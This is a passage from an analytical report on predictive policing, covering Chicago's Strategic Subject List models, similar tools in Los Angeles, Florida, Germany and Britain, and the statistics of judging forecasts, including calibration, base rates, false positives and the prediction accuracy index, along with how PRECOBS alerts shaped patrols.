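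Relying on co-arrests also limited version 1, which could not forecast a victim who had no co-arrest link to an earlier victim. Over the following year Chicago had 405 homicides. Saunders and colleagues counted 16 per cent of the victims as having at least one such link, while Hollywood gives 21 per cent in his slides for the workshop, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*. On either figure, the model could not have forecast roughly four in five victims, however well IIT drew the curve.

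### Version 5: eight attributes

IIT kept revising the model. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the police were already using version 5, which no longer used co-arrest counts. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and still listed co-arrests as an input.

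The forecast event had changed as well. The model now estimated the risk of becoming a "party to violence", Chicago's label for either the victim or the offender in a shooting, within the next 18 months. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the official description of the data, it used eight attributes:

- age at the latest arrest
- number of times the victim of a shooting
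- number of times the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- drug arrests
- gang affiliation
- the trend in recent criminal activity

Race and sex were not among them. The result was a score from 0, for extremely low risk, to 500, for extremely high risk.

The city describes the scores as reflecting a person's probability of involvement in a shooting, but they are not themselves probabilities and could do little more than rank people. A score of 400 did not mean an 80 per cent chance of involvement, and nothing suggests that it meant twice the risk of a score of 200.

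The distribution of scores made the scale even harder to interpret. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, analysed the data for the research group Upturn after the Chicago Sun-Times fought a legal battle for their release. The police had said that people came to their attention at a score of 250, but 287,404 of the 398,684 unnamed people in the file, or 72 per cent, scored above that.

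The police did not release the formula, so Posadas worked backwards from the attributes and the scores. She found that age accounted for about 89 per cent of the variance in the scores, so someone who knew only a person's age could guess the score fairly closely. Younger people scored higher. She concluded that the list added little to the familiar finding that people grow out of crime.

Her conclusion fits the file as a whole better than it fits the people with the highest scores. Most of the 398,684 people in the file had probably never suffered a gunshot wound or faced a weapons charge, so age was almost the only attribute that could vary among them, and their scores depended almost entirely on it. Nearly all of the few hundred people with the highest scores were young, so other attributes must have accounted for more of the differences among their scores.

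The model uses a person's age at the latest arrest rather than their current age, so a man last arrested at 19 counts as 19 until that arrest is too old for the model to include. If police arrest him again at 22, this attribute alone lowers his score, although his other attributes, such as the trend, would probably raise it.

The trend strongly influenced the score, but it is the least transparent attribute. Its values in the released file run from −8.2 to 7.3, and the police never explained how they or IIT calculated them. Posadas guessed that higher values meant more recent arrests, but found only a medium correlation between the trend and the date of a person's latest contact with police.

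Gang affiliation was simpler, but police officers overestimated its role. The Inspector General's office counted 64,947 confirmed gang members in version 5, or 16.3 per cent of the people with scores. One district commander estimated that about 95 per cent were gang members or associates.

### The 2019 model

On 9 January 2019 the police replaced the scores with a sixth version, renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. It used arrest and victimisation records from the past four years, gave more weight to recent incidents, and no longer included drug arrests or gang affiliation. The Chicago Police Department listed the remaining six attributes on its website in order of importance: shooting victimisation, age at the latest arrest, victimisation by aggravated battery or assault, the trend in criminal activity, weapons arrests, and arrests for violent offences.

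Sources disagree about whether the 2019 model used drug arrests and gang affiliation. *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), a chapter in the National Academies' workshop proceedings, lists both as inputs. The police and the Inspector General's office list neither. The office's list is more likely to be right because it reviewed the model directly.

In place of a score, each person now received one of five tiers. The Chicago Police Department used historical data to estimate the risk in each:

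| Tier | Of every 100 people in the tier, number involved in a shooting or homicide within 18 months |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (very high risk) | 27 to 35 |
| Tier 2 (high risk) | 15 to 27 |
| Tier 3 (moderate risk) | 5 to 15 |
| Tier 4 (low risk) | 1 to 5 |
| Tier 5 (very low risk) | At most 1 |

This improved on the old scale because a commander can look up what "tier 2" means, and an evaluator can check whether 15 to 27 per cent of the people in that tier became involved in a shooting.

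The 2019 model also used co-arrests, but differently from version 1. Hollywood described a two-stage calculation. The first stage gave each person points for his own history, and the second moved the estimates of people with many shared arrests closer together. Suppose the first stage puts one man's risk at 30 per cent and another's at 6 per cent, and police have arrested the two together four times. The second stage might change the figures to 25 and 11. A link to anyone with a high estimate could therefore raise a person's own estimate, even if nobody in the network had died, whereas in version 1 only a link to a homicide victim could.

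The three versions for which details are public compare as follows:

| | Version 1 (2013) | Version 5 (2016) | Crime and Victimization Risk Model (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast event | Becoming a homicide victim | Being the victim or offender in a shooting | Being a victim or arrestee in a shooting or homicide |
| Inputs | Co-arrest links to homicide victims | Eight attributes | Six attributes, then an adjustment for co-arrests |
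| Result | A multiple of ordinary risk, up to "500+" | A score from 0 to 500 | One of five tiers |
| People covered | 426 on the list | 399,412 with scores | 313,513 with tiers |

### From 426 names to 399,000 scores

The increase from 426 people to about 399,000 does not measure how much the list grew, because the two numbers count different things. The 426 were the people whose names the police passed on to district commanders, but the model already covered far more people in 2013. Saunders and colleagues worked with a file of 873,281 people with arrest histories, which included IIT's risk scores, and 17,754 of them had at least one link to a homicide victim.

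By version 5, IIT was calculating a score for everyone whom Chicago police had arrested in a four-year period, whether or not the offence was violent. Version 5 could rank all these people because it used attributes such as age at the latest arrest, which everyone with an arrest has. A model that counts links to victims cannot distinguish between people who have none. The police put the scores on a dashboard open to all personnel. Headquarters no longer chose a short list of names, so people began to use "the list" for everyone with a score.

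The exact membership is disputed. Posadas counted 133,474 people in the released file who had never been arrested, which would contradict the police account. The Inspector General's office found that everyone with a score had at least one arrest in the period. The office is probably right, because the scores depended most on age at the latest arrest, which doesn't exist for someone who has never been arrested. The arrest columns that Posadas used may have covered only some kinds of offence.

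The bigger gap was that people who had survived a shooting but had never been arrested received no score. The police told the Inspector General's office that they give a permanent record number to everyone they arrest and fingerprint, but not to victims, so the model could not reliably link a victim's records. Someone arrested for a misdemeanour such as speeding could therefore have a score, while someone who had just been shot but never arrested had none. Shooting victimisation was the most important attribute in the 2019 model, so the model left out people its own results gave the most reason to worry about.

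Researchers at the University of Chicago used Chicago Police Department data to build the Service Provision Risk Assessment (SPRA), which covers people who had contact with police in the past five years as arrestees or victims. According to the UChicago Crime Lab's *SPRA Research Brief* (2021), it estimates each person's risk of involvement in serious gun violence over 18 months. The forecasts go to community groups that work to prevent shootings, and never to the police.

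### One score for victims and offenders

Merging victims and offenders made some sense because many of the same people are at risk of both shooting someone and being shot, sometimes because of the same quarrel. Counting both also gives a model more outcomes, which makes it easier to fit. But a commander could not tell from the merged score whether a person was a likely target or a likely gunman, and the two call for different responses.

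The merged score also reflected victims more than offenders. Shooting victims usually appear in police files because they need a hospital, but gunmen appear only if police identify and arrest them, and in Chicago they often don't. If 100 shootings each involve one victim and one gunman, and police make an arrest in ten of them, the files contain 100 victims and ten offenders. A model fitted to those 110 people mostly describes what victims have in common.

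Hollywood therefore said the list forecast victims more than shooters. The public and many police officers thought it was a list of dangerous criminals. According to Posadas, Papachristos said in 2016 that the police had to choose whether to treat the people on the list as offenders or as potential victims. A federal grant was meant to pay for separating the two more clearly, but the 2019 model still combined them.

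Other researchers have since separated them. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people. It forecasts only whether a person will suffer a gunshot wound in the next 18 months. A high score therefore has one meaning, and the records of gunshot injuries do not depend on whether police solve the case.

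### Old scores and faulty records

Version 5 scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, although Posadas believed in 2017 that the police recalculated them every day. Each score was a forecast for the following 18 months, so the August 2016 scores expired in February 2018. The dashboard continued to show them for another eleven months.

A score that is no longer updated can be too high or too low. People who had stayed out of trouble since 2016 kept their old scores. So did anyone shot in 2017, although the new injury should have raised the score sharply. People first arrested after the last calculation had no score. Version 1 had not been kept current either, since its spreadsheet of 426 names stayed the same throughout the year that RAND studied it.

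One likely cause is that the police could not run the model on their own. They sent IIT data without names, IIT calculated the scores, and the police matched the scores back to people, so every update depended on IIT. In August 2019, when the police told the Inspector General's office that they would end the programme, they still did not have a copy of the algorithm. The federal grants, $3.8 million in total, ran out at the end of September, and the police shut the programme down on 1 November.

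The records also had faults. Some lacked the person's age at latest arrest, a serious gap in a model that relies so heavily on it. Some showed criminal activity after the person's death, and others listed more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten, which is impossible. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that such errors affected only a small percentage of people with scores, so the missing updates probably did more damage than the faulty entries.

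The office called the scores unreliable in the everyday sense that they were not an adequate basis for police work. It had not tested the model statistically. Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5, so nobody outside the development team established how well the 399,000 scores forecast shootings.

### Points instead of a model

Other American forces made person-based forecasts with simpler arithmetic. In Los Angeles, Operation LASER, a programme against gun and gang crime, gave people one point for each police contact. The rest of the formula, according to the National Academies chapter, was five points each for a violent crime on the person's record, gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation.

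If each item counted once, the only possible totals were 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, so many people would have tied. The police found the list too long to be useful and added the single points for contacts. These broke the ties, but they measured police attention as much as danger. For example, two men on parole with gang affiliations would both start at ten points. If officers happened to stop one of them four times, he would have 14 points and move up the list, which would make a fifth stop more likely.

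The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored people on their arrests and the times they had been suspects, and listed about 1,000 "prolific offenders". Scores fell with age and with the time since the latest arrest, so a person could leave the top of the list by staying out of trouble. The Los Angeles formula, as the workshop chapter gives it, did not reduce scores for either reason.

Hollywood questioned whether either scheme was a true prediction technology, because both combined the points with subjective assessments. Officers added some names on their own judgement rather than by a set procedure. Unlike IIT, neither force derived its points from data on who later offended. The five points for a handgun arrest, for example, were an official's estimate of how much such an arrest matters.

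Person-based tools are rare even in simple forms. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police told the workshop that nearly 70 per cent of American police departments have fewer than 25 officers, and that the famous examples come from large, well-funded forces. Hollywood estimated that police made almost no use of such tools in their daily work.

### RADAR-iTE

Chicago's police scored everyone with a recent arrest and then looked for the dangerous people among them. German police assessing Islamist extremists, by contrast, first decide from their investigations whom to regard as part of the extremist scene. They then use an instrument called RADAR-iTE to estimate which of these people are most likely to commit serious political violence.

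The paper *RADAR-iTE 2.0* describes RADAR-iTE as an actuarial tool for setting priorities among people already known to the police. In an actuarial assessment, the assessor records the same set of facts about each person, and a fixed rule turns them into a level of risk. Two officers who record the same facts should therefore reach the same result, even if their instincts about the person differ. The developers revised the tool into version 2.0 after police had used it for a year.

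Germany's federal government told parliament that the state security units of the regional police forces normally carry out the assessments. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) does so only in individual cases. These assessments are slower than Chicago's method, in which a computer could score hundreds of thousands of people from existing files, but the officers can use information from an investigation as well as a list of arrests.

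RADAR-iTE is also based on far fewer past cases. Chicago has enough shootings for a statistician to estimate how much each attribute matters, but Germany has had few Islamist attacks, and their perpetrators differ widely. The choice of questions therefore has to rest more on expert judgement and on cases from elsewhere. A fixed rule makes the assessments consistent, but it cannot make up for the shortage of evidence about which facts matter.

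German police still keep the kind of lists that RADAR-iTE was built to sort. On 1 January 2026, the religious extremist category included 446 *Gefährder*, people whom police think capable of a serious politically motivated crime, and 453 "relevant persons", such as leaders and supporters, according to a government answer to the Bundestag (2026). It is unclear how many of them police have assessed with RADAR-iTE, or whether version 2.0 is still current.

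### The British homicide project

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British government project to forecast who might commit murder. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* names the partners as the Ministry of Justice, the Home Office, Greater Manchester Police and London's Metropolitan Police, and says the Prime Minister's office commissioned the work. Statewatch obtained the documents through freedom of information requests, including one that the Ministry of Justice answered in October 2024 (*Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, 2024). An earlier request to the Ministry of Justice (2023) asked whether police would receive predictions from a pilot.

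The project began as the Homicide Prediction Project. According to a Guardian report in Statewatch's *Media coverage*, the government later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". It combined data from the ministry, the Police National Computer and Greater Manchester Police. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the agreement with the Manchester force covered at least 100,000 people.

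Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025) quotes the ministry's description of the project as a study to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide". The Guardian reported that researchers were also analysing information about victims of crime, which would take the data well beyond offender characteristics. Researchers might want this information because, in Chicago, earlier victimisation was among the strongest signs of later involvement in a shooting.

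Like Chicago's later models, the British project starts from the records of a very large group rather than a list of suspects. But it forecasts only who will kill, which is harder than forecasting who will shoot someone or be shot, because homicides are much rarer than shootings and the researchers have to rely on those that police have solved. Knowing what killers had in common is also not enough, because many people with the same characteristics never kill anyone.

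It is unclear whether the ministry has moved from studying risk factors to building a working tool, or whether police have received a forecast about any named person. Until police act on such forecasts, the project is research that could lead to predictive policing.

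## Why every forecast is only a probability statement

Forecasts about places and forecasts about people are both statements about the probability p that a given type of event will occur for a given unit in a given period. For a PRECOBS alert, the event is a residential burglary, the unit is a circle with a 500-metre radius, and the period is usually seven days. For Chicago's 2019 model, the event was involvement in a shooting or homicide, the unit was a person, and the period was 18 months. Many tools don't output p. A PRECOBS alert, for example, means only that p is higher than usual.

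A single outcome cannot show whether a probability forecast was right, though it can refute a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a burglary in a circle on the map at 30 per cent for the coming week. If no burglary occurs, that is consistent with the forecast, which gave that outcome a 70 per cent chance. A burglary would not refute the forecast either, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen often.

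In a report on the first Baden-Württemberg trial, Gerstner writes that predictive policing programs work with probabilities and do not pinpoint future crime scenes. Gerstner calls an IBM commercial fiction because it shows a police officer waiting outside a shop for a robber who has yet to arrive.

### Calibration and discrimination

Judging a forecasting tool requires comparing many of its forecasts with their outcomes. A tool is calibrated if events occur as often as it forecasts. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (2021) gives the example of a tool that gives certain offenders a 68 per cent chance of arrest. If the tool is calibrated, police will arrest about 68 of every 100 of them. According to the paper, calibration can be very difficult to achieve in criminal justice.

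Even a calibrated tool can be useless. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains on half of all days. The forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella the next day.

A useful tool also needs discrimination, which in statistics means ranking units where the event will happen above units where it will not. Suppose burglars strike 10 of a town's 100 map cells in a week. Tool A gives every cell a 10 per cent chance, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a commander choose where to send a patrol. Tool B gives ten cells a 90 per cent chance and the rest 50 per cent, and burglars strike six of the ten and four of the other 90. Tool B is badly calibrated, since its probabilities add up to 54 burgled cells instead of 10, but a commander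 could use it to choose patrol locations much better.

The model of Heller and colleagues, which forecasts who in Chicago will be shot, does well on both tests. The researchers sorted 327,181 people by forecast risk into 100 equal groups and compared the average forecast in each group with the share who were shot over the next 18 months. The two figures were close across the range, and also for Black, white and Hispanic people separately, except that the model may have slightly overestimated the risk of the highest-ranked Hispanic people.

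Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts, which makes it hard to interpret a probability for one named person. Dawid asks what the risk is that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months. An analyst can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but the answer changes with each characteristic added. Once the analyst has added everything known about Sam, the group contains only Sam. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

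The problem applies to everyone on Chicago's list. A man on it can have one risk as a 22-year-old, another as someone with an arrest record, and another as the friend of someone killed in a shooting. Each figure could come from a calibrated forecast. A person-based forecast in effect describes people with similar records, and the police then apply it to a named individual.

### Base rates and false positives

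Even a tool that ranks people well can be wrong about most of the people it flags when the base rate is low, meaning that the event is rare in the whole group.

In an invented city, 100 of 100,000 people will commit a serious violent crime next year. A test flags 80 per cent of these future offenders and 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
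| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,075 people flagged, 80 do offend, a hit rate of 1.6 per cent. The other 4,995 are false positives. They outnumber the hits because 5 per cent of a very large group is far more people than 80 per cent of a very small one.

The test is still informative, because a flagged person's risk is 1.6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the city as a whole. That is a relative risk of about 16, but the absolute risk is still low. Publicity for a tool tends to give the relative risk, but a police officer at someone's door needs to know the absolute risk.

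Overall accuracy is a poor guide when offenders are rare. The test classifies 95 per cent of the city correctly, but a forecast that nobody will offend would be right for 99.9 per cent. *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events* (2019) makes the same point about school shootings. The annual chance of one at a given American public school is about 0.00017, so always forecasting "no shooting" would almost always be correct but would not prevent any shootings.

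Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how strong a test has to be. His measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of future offenders that a test flags divided by the share of everyone else that it flags. In the invented city it is 80 / 5 = 16. To reach a hit rate of at least α at a base rate of π, a test needs:

likelihood ratio ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

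For a hit rate of 50 per cent, the first fraction equals 1, and the requirement depends only on the base rate:

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for a hit rate of 50 per cent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 3% | 32 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% (the invented city) | 999 |

Pollanen estimates that a high-risk label from the pretrial risk tools American courts use has a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 6. In most places, 2 to 5 per cent of released defendants are arrested again for a violent crime. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3 per cent, about 11 per cent of the people labelled high-risk would be arrested again for a violent crime.

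The AUC, a measure of ranking that evaluators often report, can hide a low hit rate. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, which is the share of the group who will offend, but the hit rate does. According to Pollanen, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a hit rate of about 70 per cent when half the group will offend but only about 10 per cent when 3 per cent will.

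The same caution applies to places. *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019) reports a mean AUC of about 90 per cent for forecasts of crime in Chicago, made a week ahead for areas about two blocks wide. The model typically caught 78 per cent of events, with a false positive rate of up to 20 per cent. If areas had crime on 5 per cent of days on average, and the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the other days, only about 17 per cent of its crime forecasts would be correct, despite the high AUC.

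A police force can raise the hit rate by flagging fewer people, but its list will then include fewer of the eventual victims. Of the 500 people with the highest forecasts from Heller and colleagues' model, 83 (16.6 per cent) suffered a gunshot wound within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the whole city. The study's figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 23, well above Pollanen's range for court tools. But those 83 were only 2 per cent of the city's 4,244 shooting victims. When the researchers extended the list to 4,244 people, it included 11.5 per cent of the victims, and the hit rate fell to 11.5 per cent.

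### How accurate Chicago's list was

For version 1 of the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their co-arrest links to homicide victims, Saunders and colleagues counted homicides over the year from March 2013:

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.70% |
| Other arrestees linked to a homicide victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Arrestees without such a link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
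| Residents without a record | almost 2 million | 85 | 0.003% |

The list had 426 names, enough to include all 405 of the city's homicide victims that year, but it included only three of them. The other 423 people on the list survived the year.

Saunders and colleagues also report that people on the list were 233 times more likely to become homicide victims than the average Chicago resident, but the figure comes from comparing them with residents who had no record. Even for that comparison, it is probably too high, because 85 deaths among almost 2 million people is a rate slightly above 0.004 per cent, which would make the ratio about 160. The city as a whole had 405 homicides among some 2.7 million people, a rate of 0.015 per cent, and the listed people's risk was about 47 times that.

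The most useful comparison is with the other arrestees who had links to victims, because the model was meant to identify the people at highest risk in that group. The listed people's risk was about twice as high. The paper's discussion misprints the rate for the linked arrestees as 0.036 per cent instead of 0.36, which makes the listed people's risk seem almost 20 times as high.

Three deaths are too few to measure the list's accuracy closely, since the same underlying risk could easily have led to one death or five. The results also did not reflect the model alone, because staff had left out some people with high scores. Saunders and colleagues did not set out to validate the model, and they did not measure how well it ranked people.

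If police had also listed the other 17,754 linked arrestees, they would have included 64 more victims who died that year, along with 17,690 people who did not.

The figures look better for shootings in general, which are much more common than homicides. During the year, 29 of the 426 (6.8 per cent) were either shot or arrested for a shooting, compared with about 3 per cent of the other linked arrestees.

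The list's developers reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version of the model were involved in gun violence over 18 months. At a steady rate, 6.8 per cent in 12 months would become about 10 per cent in 18, so the longer period explains only part of the increase. The rest may come from a better model, a stricter choice of names or a broader definition of involvement. Even on the developers' figure, about 284 of the 400 were not involved.

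In his slides for the National Academies workshop, Hollywood called the Chicago forecasts statistically valid but "too weak and general to directly inform further action". Both judgements fit the numbers, because people on the list faced a much higher risk than most residents, but almost all of them would have survived the year even if the police had done nothing.

### How accurate PRECOBS was

The best evidence on PRECOBS comes from the second Baden-Württemberg trial, in 2017–18, in which the police withheld some accepted alerts from local stations so that researchers could compare them with alerts that went out. Gerstner and Dohse checked whether another burglary followed within seven days. They counted burglaries inside the 500-metre circle and, separately, across the developer's larger area, which takes in the near-repeat area and its fringe:

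| Withheld alerts | Number | Burglary followed in the circle | Burglary followed in the larger area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 18 | 6 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Created by operators | 56 | 9 (16%) | 11 (20%) |

No follow-up burglary occurred in the circle after 67 per cent of the automatic alerts and 84 per cent of the operators' alerts. The automatic alerts appear to have been about twice as accurate, but there were only 18 of them, so the six hits could easily have been four or eight.

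The 33 per cent hit rate for PRECOBS doesn't show that it forecasts better than Chicago's list, which had a rate of 0.7 per cent for homicide. Burglary is much more common than homicide, and a circle of 0.8 square kilometres can contain hundreds of homes. A fair assessment would compare the 33 per cent with the chance of a burglary in the same circle in an ordinary week. The trial's hit rates do not include that figure.

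Gerstner found that in the winters from 2012 to 2015, a burglary in Stuttgart's near-repeat areas was 2.25 times as likely to be followed by another within 500 metres and seven days as it would have been without any near-repeat pattern. If a circle of that radius would ordinarily have a burglary in one week out of ten, a ratio of 2.25 would raise the chance to a little over one in five, so most alerts would still end without a burglary.

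### Area, time and type of crime

A forecaster can raise the hit rate by making the forecast less specific. In the table above, the same alerts have a higher hit rate over the larger area, which is on average more than twice the size of the circle. The 291 alerts sent to patrols in the winters of 2015–16 and 2017–18 also show this pattern. About 25 per cent of them were followed by a burglary within 600 metres, and 40 per cent by a burglary somewhere in the developer's larger area.

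A forecast is more likely to come true if it covers a longer period or a larger area. If a map cell has a 5 per cent chance of a burglary each day, the chance of at least one is about 30 per cent over a week and 79 per cent over 30 days. A forecast of a burglary somewhere in Stuttgart this winter is practically certain to come true, but it is too broad to help a commander decide where and when to send officers.

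The hit rate depends on the type of crime because base rates differ. Pollanen puts the share of American defendants whom police arrest again for any offence before trial at 20 to 30 per cent. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 25 per cent, the hit rate is 57 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for violent crime at a base rate of 3 per cent. A developer can therefore get a higher hit rate by forecasting common offences, which are often the least serious.

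### The prediction accuracy index

Criminologists correct for area with the prediction accuracy index (PAI), which Chainey and colleagues introduced in 2008. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) gives the formula:

PAI = (n / N) / (a / A)

- n is the number of crimes in the flagged area during the forecast period.
- N is the number of crimes in the whole city.
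- a is the size of the flagged area.
- A is the size of the whole city.

Writers on the index usually use "hit rate" for n / N, the share of all crimes that fell in the flagged area. In the discussion of Chicago and PRECOBS above, the hit rate is the share of flagged people or places for which the event occurred.

*A note on averaging prediction accuracy, Green's functions and other kernels* (2021) includes two examples. A map that captures half of the crimes in half of the area has an index of 1, which is no better than choosing areas at random. A map that captures 80 per cent of the crimes in 20 per cent of the area has an index of 4.

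The index is also biased towards very small areas. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020) gives an example in which one model flags the three worst hot spots in a city, which make up 3 per cent of the area and contain 27 per cent of the crime. Its index is 9. Another model flags a single hot spot with 1 per cent of the area and 10 per cent of the crime. Its index is 10, so it scores higher even though it misses far more crime.

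The paper's remedy is to raise the area share a / A to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing by it. A power of 1 gives the ordinary index, and a power of 0 ignores area. With a power of 0.5, the model with three hot spots scores about 1.56 and the model with one scores 1.0. Choosing the power means judging how much area a force can patrol.

*Burglary in London* (2019) describes another measure, the prediction efficiency index, which compares a map with the best possible map of the same size. If a flagged area contained 10 per cent of burglaries and the best area of the same size would have contained 25 per cent, the efficiency is 0.4. The index is helpful when crime is so spread out that no map could have a high PAI.

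The PAI measures the density of crime in the flagged area relative to the density in the whole city, so it has the same weakness as the "233 times" figure in Chicago. Suppose a city has 10,000 equal cells and ten burglaries a day, and a tool flags 100 cells that together contain one of the ten. The PAI is 10, but 99 of the 100 flagged cells have no burglary that day.

### Scores, records and police action

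A hit rate or an index is only as informative as the score and the records it is based on. If a score is not a probability, such as Chicago's from 0 to 500, a developer can convert it into one by looking up how often people with each score were later involved in a shooting. The conversion makes the number easier to understand, but it doesn't improve the choice of people to flag. Pollanen proves that any conversion that preserves the ranking also preserves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off. If a score of 400 converts to a 12 per cent risk, flagging everyone above 12 per cent selects the same people as flagging everyone above 400.

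The probability also refers to recorded events. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that PredPol therefore forecasts policing more than crime. This criticism applies more to drug offences than to burglaries, and strongly to forecasts of who will shoot someone. Heller and colleagues note that in the early 2010s, fewer than 10 per cent of non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest, so a forecast of arrests for shootings could be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about who fires the guns.

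Uneven records can lower the hit rate for some groups even when the groups offend at the same rate. Pollanen gives an invented example in which 3 per cent of people in each of two groups will commit a violent crime. The tool counts ten yes-or-no risk markers, such as earlier arrests. Among people who will not offend, each marker appears in 15 per cent of the lightly policed group and 35 per cent of the heavily policed one. With the same cut-off for both groups, the hit rate is 64 per cent in the lightly policed group and 11 per cent in the other. The example assumes that heavier policing adds markers only to people who will not offend. When Pollanen lets it add some to future offenders as well, the gap shrinks from about sixfold to about fivefold.

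Police action can also change the outcome. If a patrol scares off a burglar, the alert was correct, but it looks like a false positive because no burglary follows. Gerstner addresses this by testing accuracy and effect separately. The withheld alerts are the better measure of PRECOBS's accuracy because they could not prompt patrols. They are still an imperfect test, because police patrol more after any burglary, with or without an alert.

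In Chicago, arrests may have made the forecasts look more accurate. Of the 29 listed people involved in shootings, police arrested nine for a shooting. Police told Saunders and colleagues that after a shooting, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. Some of those nine might not have been arrested if they had not been on the list, but their arrests still counted as correct forecasts.

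### How much error is tolerable

Supporters of these tools can point out that all police judgement is probabilistic. An officer who stops a nervous driver is guessing, as is a commander who sends patrols where he expects trouble, and usually nobody counts how often they are wrong. Pollanen's formula applies to human judgement as much as to software. Evaluators can at least check a written forecast, as Saunders and colleagues did with the 426 names. This is a strong argument for recording forecasts, but it doesn't show that any particular hit rate is good enough.

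Police judgement also often rests on stronger evidence than a forecast. Suppose a witness sees a burglar in a red jacket, and minutes later officers find a man in a red jacket two streets away. The crime has certainly happened, and the jacket rules out almost everyone else nearby. In Pollanen's terms, the likelihood ratio is high. When a forecast is based on old records, most of the people being compared have similar records, and the crime may never happen.

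How much error is tolerable depends on what police do to the people they flag. Saunders and colleagues argue that false positives matter less when the response is harmless and cheap, and can become a huge problem when it is invasive and expensive. They cite a study that flagged police officers only if they had at least an even chance of being a real problem. That threshold gives equal weight to missing a bad officer and flagging a good one. By the same reasoning, the 1.6 per cent hit rate in the invented city means about 62 false positives for every hit, so acting on it makes sense only if missing an offender is at least 62 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

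About five in six of the 500 people at highest risk in Chicago would not be shot even without help. That ratio may be acceptable for a support programme, because most of them would lose little by receiving help they didn't need. Heller and colleagues calculate that such a programme would be worth up to $190,900 per person if it halved participants' chance of suffering a gunshot wound. They still see legal, ethical and practical barriers to using the same forecasts for law enforcement.

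Detention requires a much higher standard. At a hit rate of 11 per cent, courts would have to detain about nine people to prevent one violent offence. US federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous before a judge can order detention on that ground. In a survey published in 1982, federal judges put that standard at about 75 per cent on average. Pollanen uses such thresholds only for comparison, since courts do not usually express dangerousness as a percentage.

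A false alarm from a place-based forecast mainly wastes patrol time, as long as officers only drive through the area. If they also stop and question people there, it burdens passers-by too. A one-in-three chance of a burglary somewhere in a circle over seven days is a reasonable basis for a patrol, but it gives officers almost no reason to suspect any particular person walking through the circle.

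## What police do with each kind of forecast

In Baden-Württemberg, every PRECOBS alert required patrols, and officers on those patrols stopped and questioned an average of 16.5 people per alert inside the marked circles. In Chicago, district commanders received names instead of places, and headquarters did not tell them what to do with the names.

### A PRECOBS alert on patrol

In the first six months of the first Baden-Württemberg trial, from 31 October 2015 to 30 April 2016, operators sent 183 alerts to local stations, half of them within two hours of the data import. The station then had to step up patrols in the alert's circle at the recommended times until the alert expired.

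Officers mainly aimed to deter burglars rather than catch them. They drove through the circle, walked it in uniform or plain clothes, checked people's identities, inspected vehicles and occasionally talked to residents. Police in the region do all of this every winter, and the alert changed only where and when they did it.

Gerstner used anonymised GPS data from police cars to compare the police presence in a circle during an alert with the presence at other times. Presence rose in about 94 per cent of alerts, by 73 per cent on average. The median increase was 49 per cent, and a few much larger increases raised the average.

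The second measure came from the officers, who logged their patrols in the case system under the alert's number. An average alert received about 48 officer-hours of patrol, by teams averaging 2.8 officers. Two officers patrolling for three hours count as six officer-hours. Spread evenly over seven days, the average alert put a team in the circle for about two and a half hours a day, with no extra patrol the rest of the time. The recommended times therefore mattered, since a patrol at the wrong hour would miss the burglars it was meant to deter.

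The logs also recorded an average of 16.5 identity checks and 9.4 vehicle checks per alert. If those averages held for all 183 alerts, officers made about 3,000 identity checks and 1,700 vehicle checks in the circles over the six months. Some of these would have happened without PRECOBS. The alerts included details of the original burglary but no description of a suspect, so officers had to decide for themselves whom to check.

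### Stuttgart and Karlsruhe

The same kind of alert led to more patrol hours in Stuttgart than in the Karlsruhe area, which includes the city of Pforzheim and several rural districts. In the second trial, from August 2017 to June 2018, operators sent 156 alerts in Stuttgart and 39 in the Karlsruhe area. Gerstner and Dohse report an average of 79 hours per alert in Stuttgart and 31 in Karlsruhe, with medians of 57 and 12 hours.

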